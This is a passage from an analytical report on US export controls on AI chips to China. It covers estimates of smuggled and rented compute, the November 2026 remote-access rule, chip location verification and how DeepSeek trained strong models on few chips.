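For the first, Epoch AI added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together about nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI then adjusted this total down because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived, and up to allow for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

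The adjustment for undetected smuggling affects the estimate most. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the trade, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2.8 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to chip smuggling.

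The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. The model assumes there were between 38 and 150 that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips annually, and adds chips for buyers who don't use such sellers. The resulting median is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

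The two methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring. Other published estimates give less independent support than they seem to, because several share a source. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk built its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents on that work, and Epoch AI based much of its grey-market model on it. All these estimates also depend on the same few cases. For example, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro indictment appeared.

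Epoch AI published its figures in April 2026, months before reports that Nvidia had located nearly all of Megaspeed's chips. Without Megaspeed, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100-equivalents. The median estimate would fall by less, because the model already included the possibility that none of those chips had gone to China.

### The gap in the trade records

Customs records can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap of $3.2 billion.

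If all of that were AI servers at the prices in the Super Micro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Adding this to the other estimates would be wrong because they may include the same servers.

Legal trade could also explain the discrepancy. China records the country where goods were made, while exporting countries record the country they ship to. If a factory in Malaysia sells an ordinary server to a dealer in Singapore, who legally resells it to China, China records an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia has factories that could produce this effect on a large scale. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reported that Super Micro's new capacity in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. General-purpose servers, which China may buy freely, also share a customs code with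 AI servers.

The same difference in record-keeping could hide smuggling. A server built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia should appear in China's records as Taiwanese, so it would not show up in the Malaysian gap. The real amount smuggled through Malaysia could therefore be well above or well below $3 billion.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China. It attributes part of the gap to origin rules and ordinary servers. Its best evidence that many of the machines are AI servers is their price. Trade through Indonesia and Malaysia averages $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Legal sales of Nvidia's H200 may have contributed to that rise, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of those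 chips had entered mainland China by November 2026.

SemiAnalysis concludes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s at 1.25 kilowatts each, the rate implied by Sastry and colleagues' figures for a large cluster. This total is almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate but within its range, and it covers most of another year of trade. SemiAnalysis sells the supply-chain data behind the figure and has not published all of it, so outsiders can't fully check it.

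C4ADS counted only chips that public documents mention by name, and found far fewer. Kondi identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth a combined $13.4 million. Chinese universities and research institutes also bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. These records are good evidence that restricted chips reach China and that buyers with defence ties get some of them, but they don't indicate how many arrive in total.

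### How much of China's compute comes from outside the rules

Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, according to Grunewald. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, arrives at a similar share and shows how uncertain it is:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share |
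|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | 16% |

ChinaTalk took the figures for legal imports and Chinese chips mostly from company reports and Epoch AI's data. For rented chips, it added up known data centre projects, simulated the possible size of each, and allowed for undiscovered ones. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, is nearly the same.

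Together, smuggled and rented chips make up 52 percent of that total. With the other two sources at their medians, the share would be 37 percent if both estimates were at the bottom of their ranges and 70 percent if both were at the top. "Almost half" is a reasonable summary, but the evidence would also fit a third or two-thirds.

Rented chips account for more than two-thirds of that combined share, and renting them was mostly legal. Smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the compute physically inside China by ChinaTalk's figures and about a third by Epoch AI's, a large addition to what Huawei and its Chinese competitors can supply. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute is only roughly 3 percent of the global stock.

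Smuggling could still raise the limit on what China can do in AI. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled compute is about as much as xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the end of 2025. A single Chinese company with all the smuggled chips could compete with xAI, but the chips are spread among many buyers. Nvidia also won't repair smuggled clusters, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers can keep them running.

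### A bad rule or bad enforcement?

Smuggling on this scale shows that the controls have leaked badly, but the enforcement record suggests that governments could have stopped much more of it.

US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not add it to the Entity List until November 2026, the first addition in over a year. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it held back the listing for months while the Treasury Secretary and others pressed for it. If those reports are right, the delay was due to politics as well as a lack of investigators.

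Enforcement also depends on the countries the chips pass through, because selling controlled chips is not illegal inside China. As late as June 2025, Malaysia did not treat Nvidia servers as controlled goods, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). Later that year, it introduced permits for shipments of American AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reported that customs seized 72 servers worth about US$13 million in June 2026. In October, Malaysia intercepted another shipment worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The two shipments together are worth less than 1 percent of the $3.2 billion gap in the earlier trade records.

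Prices give another measure of how well the controls work. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a Chinese company with a fixed budget would get only half to two-thirds as many chips as it could buy legally. So even a leaky ban reduces volume, but with a markup of that size it works more like a heavy tax. The premium should rise if enforcement improves.

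Large-scale smuggling should be fairly easy to spot. Grunewald observes that in most of the known cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for, and still got them. Suppliers can also quickly stop shipping when they expect consequences. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia has had its manufacturers stop sending AI servers to all of these countries except Brazil. This kind of enforcement hurts honest customers too. Even before the rule came out, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

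Rhodium Group's model projects that the United States would have about 6 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027 on its current path, and 12 times as much if Washington stopped smuggling, restricted renting and withdrew the H200 licences. The model doesn't show how much of that difference comes from smuggling alone, and it assumes that the enforcement works. By 2030 the United States would have 5 to 17 times as much compute, depending mainly on how many chips China can make for itself.

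The case for "weakly enforced" is therefore good for large orders. A company that needs 50,000 chips has to find a supplier, a shipper and a great deal of money, and it leaves a trail at each step. The case is much weaker for buyers that need only a few dozen chips. No plausible amount of policing will stop every order of that size, and some of those buyers are the research institutes with defence ties that the controls were meant to reach.

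### Checking where the chips are

Nvidia's difficulty in counting Megaspeed's chips has strengthened the case for having chips report their own location. In one approach, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key so that another device can't answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. This gives only a rough location, but it is enough to tell Malaysia from China, since Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away.

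The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

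The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of the timed replies. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, since a company that knows the date can move things before the inspectors come. Rehman has no legal training, but the Megaspeed case supports the point. Nvidia's visits in 2025 found nothing wrong, but its count soon afterwards came up 50,000 chips short.

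The committee's text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In November 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence bill. Even if it passes, chips already in China will stay there, although they will become less valuable as newer ones appear. Location checks would also not stop a data centre in Malaysia from renting its chips to a company in Beijing, because the chips would stay in Malaysia.

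## Chips rented abroad and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent any number of restricted chips abroad without a licence, and many came to depend on this.

### Why renting was legal

Export law mostly covers goods, such as a machine that is shipped abroad or passed on to someone else there. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS similarly held that a foreign customer could use a program on an American server without this counting as an export, so long as the customer couldn't download it.

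This made sense when officials mainly worried about who held a machine, because a holder can take it apart or move it to a weapons laboratory and a renter can't. But an AI developer only needs the machine's computing power. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, as Rogelberg reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (2026).

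Under the October 2023 rule, Alibaba needed a licence to buy H100s for a data centre of its own in Malaysia because it is headquartered in China. But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy the same chips and rent them to Alibaba. The New York Times reported such an arrangement in Johor, Malaysia, where the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

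In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, calls such arrangements loopholes that China has been "exploiting for years". Huang told the Senate that remote access was "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. He had a financial interest in that view, but the history supports it. BIS had stated its position in writing twice, and the Biden and Trump administrations both left it in place while they tightened the rules on shipping chips.

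### How much Chinese companies rent

Rented chips are probably China's largest source of AI compute. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide about a million H100-equivalents, or 36 percent of the total. About 13 percent of China's remote access to American chips runs through data centres in the United States and the rest through data centres in other countries, according to a December 2026 estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group.

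Konstantin Pilz, who founded the group, told Rogelberg that renting is a predictable way to get access to the chips. Renters also get newer hardware than China can legally import, and the data centre's owner maintains the machines, whereas Nvidia won't repair smuggled ones.

In August 2026, US officials were mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, a practice that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had drawn attention to (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

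Renting has one drawback for China compared with owning chips. A data centre can cut off a customer, by choice or under pressure from Washington, but nobody can recall a chip that has already reached Shenzhen.

### What the rule requires

Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere abroad if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to shipments of chips and does not declare remote use to be an export. BIS decides on licence applications case by case.

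Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the rule harder to dodge:

- **Changes of use.** Suppose a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company. The operator then needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export.
- **Linked data centres.** BIS adds together the compute of sites that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator can't avoid the rule by splitting one cluster between two buildings.
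- **Foreign-made servers.** US export law often ignores a small share of American content in a foreign product. That exception does not apply here, so putting a controlled chip in a foreign-made server does not free it from the rule.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Their chips have already been exported, so the main penalty is that the operator may not get any more. That would be serious for a company planning to expand, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments, so there may be a legal fight over them.

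The rule separately requires a licence for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only these country licences, so an American cloud company in Johor still needs permission to receive chips to serve large Chinese customers.

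The remote-access control depends on what the supplier knows, and a customer may lie about who will use the chips or hide its Chinese parent behind a chain of companies. The country licences make up for this weakness in the five countries by letting BIS examine a sale before the chips leave, even if the supplier suspects nothing. The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

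### The threshold in chips

The rule defines significant compute as more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 1.25 kilowatts each, they would draw a little under one megawatt. Fewer of the newer chips are needed. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, so the threshold equals about 220 B300s, or roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

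This is very little compute for training a leading model. xAI had about 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly 900 times as much. It is more useful for running a model. If one copy occupies 30 chips, 760 H100s can run 25 copies, which could serve a research institute or a mid-sized company but not a popular consumer app.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have been more generous to small buyers in other countries. It allowed shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to a single recipient as too small to pose a significant security risk, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s a year. The new threshold is less than half as large and limits the total at a data centre rather than annual shipments. But it covers compute for Chinese companies, which could not use the older allowance.

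Because the threshold applies to data centres, a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Replacing all the compute that ChinaTalk counted as rented would be impractical, since it would take more than 1,400 such sites, but replacing a small part of it might be feasible.

Splitting the work in this way suits inference much better than training. Copies of a finished model can answer different users without communicating, so it hardly matters if they run in different cities. The chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, and connecting sites well enough for that would probably make them linked data centres. The small-scale exemption therefore lets Chinese companies run some inference but does little to increase the size of their largest training runs.

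### What stays open

The largest gap is inside the United States. Although the rule refers to data centres "wherever located", it requires a licence only for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Nvidia's sale of a chip to a cloud company in Virginia is none of these, so the company can still rent the chip to ByteDance. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

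The Center for Technology and Statecraft thinks ByteDance accounts for most of the Chinese use of American data centres. It estimates that by the end of 2026 the company will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips there, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. If these are B300s, the central estimate is about 270 times the rule's threshold. Some of the chips may be unrelated to Chinese AI models, since ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's US business.

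Chinese companies may be reluctant to move much more of their work to the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that they prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders. That would deter a laboratory with secrets more than a company running a shopping app.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media or products in an online shop. BIS reasons that they don't pose the same security threat. But ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develop leading AI models. Many chips can do both jobs, and an operator that rents out whole machines may not know which one its customer is running.

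If the rule stopped all Chinese renting outside the United States and nothing replaced it, China would lose nearly 900,000 of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate, or just under a third. The actual loss will be smaller because of the exemptions, any licences BIS grants, and evasion.

Enforcement will be difficult for familiar reasons. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that officials lack the means to track AI chips at scale, that buyers can work through subsidiaries and intermediaries, and that allies have usually had looser rules. Remote use is even harder to check because the chips can be at their declared location, so an inspector would have to find out which company is logged in and who owns it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS, but BIS has to enforce it.

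In early December, SemiAnalysis forecast that large Chinese cloud companies would double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029, Rogelberg reports.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls on chips to cover their use over a network. An earlier version stalled in the Senate as part of a larger package on China. The House passed a revised bill with support from both parties in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December.

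A law of this kind could cover data centres inside the United States, which involve no chip exports. Like the MATCH Act, it would also be harder to undo than a BIS rule.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that industry groups and foreign governments object to giving Washington such broad power over a service that crosses many borders. A law would also have to define what counts as access. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 chips to train a model clearly has access to them, but a company that pays for answers from an American chatbot is also using American chips remotely, and so is a Chinese tourist who asks it for directions. Cloud companies would need a way to tell these cases apart.

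### How far enforcement could widen the gap

In December 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group compared how two possible American policies would affect the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. On the current path, the ratio would be about 6 to 1 in 2027.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip output | 2030, strong Chinese chip output |
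|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Robust enforcement here means restricting remote access, stopping smuggling and withdrawing the H200 licences. If the American total stays the same, widening the gap from 6 to 12 times means Chinese firms have half as much compute as they would otherwise. The November rule covers only part of one of these three measures, so it is unlikely to double the gap by itself.

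The deal would let Chinese companies keep renting, but through large American cloud companies that Washington can supervise. Rhodium Group assumes that the United States puts an end to smuggling and unregulated renting in this scenario too, which is presumably why the gap in 2027 is slightly larger than on the current path. The gap then shrinks as Chinese companies rent more.

In 2030, Chinese firms would have 3.4 times as much compute under the deal as under enforcement (17 divided by 5) if Chinese chip production is weak, but only 1.7 times as much (5 divided by 3) if it is strong. Controls on renting therefore matter much more if the controls on chipmaking equipment also hold. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will remain about four years behind Nvidia fits the weak case better, but Rhodium Group treats both as possible.

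Whether the 2027 or the 2030 figures matter more depends on how quickly AI that helps to build its own successors would give the leading country a decisive advantage, which is disputed. If it happens soon, as some supporters of strict controls believe, a twelvefold lead in 2027 could be very valuable even if it later shrinks. If the effects build up slowly, the 2030 figures matter more, and a policy that drove China to make its own chips faster could be self-defeating.

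Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and influence within the White House keeps shifting. These ratios compare computing power, and having twelve times the compute does not make a country's models twelve times as good.

### The first weeks

Suppliers and data centre operators reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Super Micro told customers in the four Southeast Asian countries that they could not ship servers already on order, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Other operators in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300 fell about 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November.

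The fall in price fits with Chinese customers leaving and operators having idle chips, but it comes from a single index over a few weeks, some of them before the rule came out. The Megaspeed scandal was also making suppliers and banks nervous about Southeast Asia at the time. The halted shipments are better evidence because companies were giving up sales, but they mainly show that suppliers fear the rule, not how much compute Chinese laboratories have lost.

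On 26 November Reuters reported on two of those laboratories, in a story carried by The Business Times. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had planned to release its new top model, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. According to one source, the company hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expected that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it lost its overseas computing entirely.

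These reports are weaker evidence about the rule than the headlines suggest. The rule can't have caused much of Z.ai's delay, because the company was already behind schedule when the rule was a week old, and existing services still had most of their 90 days left. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' efforts to prevent distillation.

The sourcing is also thin. Two people told Reuters that GLM-5.5 was late, but only one gave the reasons and the new forecast. The sources were anonymous, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. People inside a company may prefer to blame Washington for a delay that has other causes, and large AI models are often late. The missed date is fairly credible because anyone can see that the model isn't out, but the explanation deserves less trust.

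Moonshot's estimate is a forecast, but the arithmetic is reasonable. A training run of a given size takes about twice as long on half the chips. If Moonshot lost 36 percent of its compute, the average rented share in ChinaTalk's estimate, a six-month interval would become about nine months. A company that rents more than average could easily reach twelve. Moonshot could also train a smaller model or improve an existing one. Z.ai improved an existing model with 750 billion parameters to make GLM-5.4, which it released on 23 November. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size.

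If Moonshot's release interval doubled from six months to twelve, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. This would add about three months to its average lag behind the American leaders, even if each new model were as close to them on release day as before. The first real evidence should come after 17 February 2027, when the grace period for existing services ends.

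Chinese analysts expect the rule to hurt training more than everyday use. China's Ministry of Commerce has condemned it as interference in normal trade, but commentators in the state-run Global Times were more measured. The telecom analyst Xiang Ligang conceded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are expensive (Tao, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, 2026). Xiang thinks China can still match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, says Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many inference tasks.

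A state newspaper has little reason to exaggerate the effect of American controls, so its concession about training should be taken seriously. Its optimism about everyday use is to be expected, but there is some evidence for it. Tao cites a Chinese government agency's estimate that generative AI had reached over 700 million users in China by mid-2026. But that was before the rule, when Chinese companies could still rent as many chips abroad as they could pay for.

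In July 2025 AI Frontiers had found nearly the opposite, with Chinese models close to American ones on benchmarks but a possible shortage of chips for running them at scale. Both findings could be right for their time, because Chinese laboratories could rent large clusters for training in 2025, and Huawei has since made many more chips suited to inference. If the rule holds, it could reduce how capable China's best models can become, while Chinese factories gradually ease the limit on how widely they can be run.

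## DeepSeek and training with fewer chips

A Chinese laboratory that loses a third of its compute can compensate by learning to train equally good models with a third less. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, is the best-known laboratory to have trained strong models on few chips. In its own tests, its V3 model of December 2024 performed about as well as leading American models such as GPT-4o. In January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent in a day, according to the commentary *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek's savings were real, but they don't show that the export controls failed, although many people concluded that they had and that good AI no longer needed so many chips.

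### How V3 saved compute

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took less than two months and 2.66 million chip-hours. Later stages brought the total to 2.79 million.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which is a word or part of a word. This design is called a mixture of experts. Most layers contain many small networks, called experts. For each token, the model scores the experts and runs only the eight that score highest, plus any that all tokens share. If the scoring kept favouring the same few experts, the chips holding the others would be mostly idle. DeepSeek therefore adjusted the scores slightly after each training step, lowering those of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones.

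Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, two to run the model forwards and four to work out how to adjust it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is roughly:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, the run would have needed 18 times as much computation. But such a model would have been better than V3, so the fair comparison is with a smaller ordinary model of the same quality. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the saving on that basis at about twofold, a figure they took from earlier research.

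DeepSeek also reduced the memory the model needs for attention, which lets it use earlier text. A model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. V3 stores one much smaller set and expands it when needed. This mainly helps when people use the model, because the stored numbers take up high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei in particular is short of.

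DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so when a large block of values is scaled to fit the biggest one, the small values get rounded away. DeepSeek instead scaled the values in small groups, such as 128 at a time, kept running totals in a more precise format, and left the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit numbers.

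The H800's weak point was its links to other chips, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with BIS's October 2022 rule. V3's experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them, and at first DeepSeek's chips needed about as much time for communication as for computation. DeepSeek partly worked around the slow links by running communication and computation at the same time and by sending each token to no more than four servers. These methods would help on any chips, but they helped more because the links were slow.

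### R1 and reinforcement learning

DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the V3 base model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the model generated 16 answers to each question and a simple program checked whether a mathematical result was correct or whether code passed its tests. DeepSeek didn't need people to write worked solutions for this stage.

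The training compares each answer with the others in its group. An answer's score, called the advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An older method, PPO, usually trains a second network to estimate the reward an unfinished answer will earn. Using the group's average instead removes the need for that network.

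R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek then made R1, using some worked examples and further rounds of training to make its answers more readable. All of this took 147,000 H800 hours, about 5 percent of what V3 needed. Reasoning took unusually little computing to add. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that on some benchmarks it helped as much as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

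R1 uses more compute every time it answers, because it learned during training to write hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning first. DeepSeek eventually let R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens. A laboratory with few chips can build a more capable model this way, but it can serve fewer users with those chips.

### The $5.6 million and the H800

People often quote $5.6 million as the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early R1-series model, whose training cost is also excluded.

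Outside estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The $294,000 for R1 is also incomplete because it excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

Still, the cost of the final run shows how much compute another laboratory would need if it already knew the method. DeepSeek published much of its method, so a competent imitator could skip many of the failed experiments.

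DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the October 2022 rule and could legally sell there until October 2023. The Decoder reports that Nvidia has confirmed these chips arrived before the restrictions applied. V3 therefore mainly shows that the first rule was too loose, and the other common mistake is to treat it as a model that China trained in spite of a ban.

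US officials suspect that DeepSeek also had other chips. They told Reuters in June 2025 that it had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the controls began, according to CTV News, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek later acknowledged that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them to prepare for R1. Chinese companies could buy A100s until October 2022, so owning them doesn't prove smuggling.

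DeepSeek's account of training V3 is plausible without hidden chips. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by 2.66 million chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. That is roughly a sixth of the H800's top speed with 8-bit numbers and a third of its top speed with 16-bit ones, an ordinary rate for a large training run. Smuggled H100s could still have helped with the experiments that the published figures leave out.

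### Who gains when training gets cheaper

A cheaper training method helps the laboratory that invented it, but it helps rivals too if they learn of it. Konstantin Pilz, who later founded the Center for Technology and Statecraft, examined the consequences with two co-authors a year before V3 came out. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, described training as two conversions. A laboratory turns money into operations, at a rate that depends on the price and speed of chips, and turns operations into performance, at a rate that depends on its algorithms:

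performance = algorithms(hardware(investment))

Export controls make each operation more expensive for Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek got more performance out of each operation.

Better efficiency has two effects in this model. The access effect is that reaching a given performance takes less money, so more laboratories can do it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget buys a better model than before, which also benefits the laboratory with the largest budget. Weaker laboratories keep matching the leader's old results, but by then the leader has better ones.

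V3 shows how large both effects can be. Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-4, from 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. V3 used about a third of that number and did as well as American models newer than GPT-4 in DeepSeek's tests. A data centre abroad may still rent about 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. At DeepSeek's efficiency, those chips could repeat V3's pre-training in about five months.

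The 660,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had at the end of 2025 could in principle do the same work in four hours. No laboratory could split the job that finely, but xAI could use DeepSeek's published methods in a vastly larger run. American laboratories stayed ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, followed by a model from Anthropic and another from OpenAI. That fits the performance effect, though American laboratories also had more money and perhaps better data.

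The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone can use new methods, and that laboratories have only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption in turn. The largest investors have increased their spending much faster than others, which widens their lead. They also keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none about GPT-4 in 2023. Published weights and stolen models narrow that lead by giving weaker laboratories capabilities they couldn't have trained. American companies claim that DeepSeek learned from the answers of models such as Claude. If so, some of its apparent efficiency came from American compute.

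The leader also loses its advantage when performance on a task has little room left to improve. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger computer now adds little. But in direct competition between people or companies, such as financial trading, even a small advantage can be worth a great deal.

### Do the gains depend on scale?

Pilz and colleagues left open how much each laboratory gains from a new method. A method that makes training ten times as efficient for everyone leaves the ratio between two laboratories' effective compute unchanged. But some methods may help large training runs more than small ones, which would favour whoever has the most chips.

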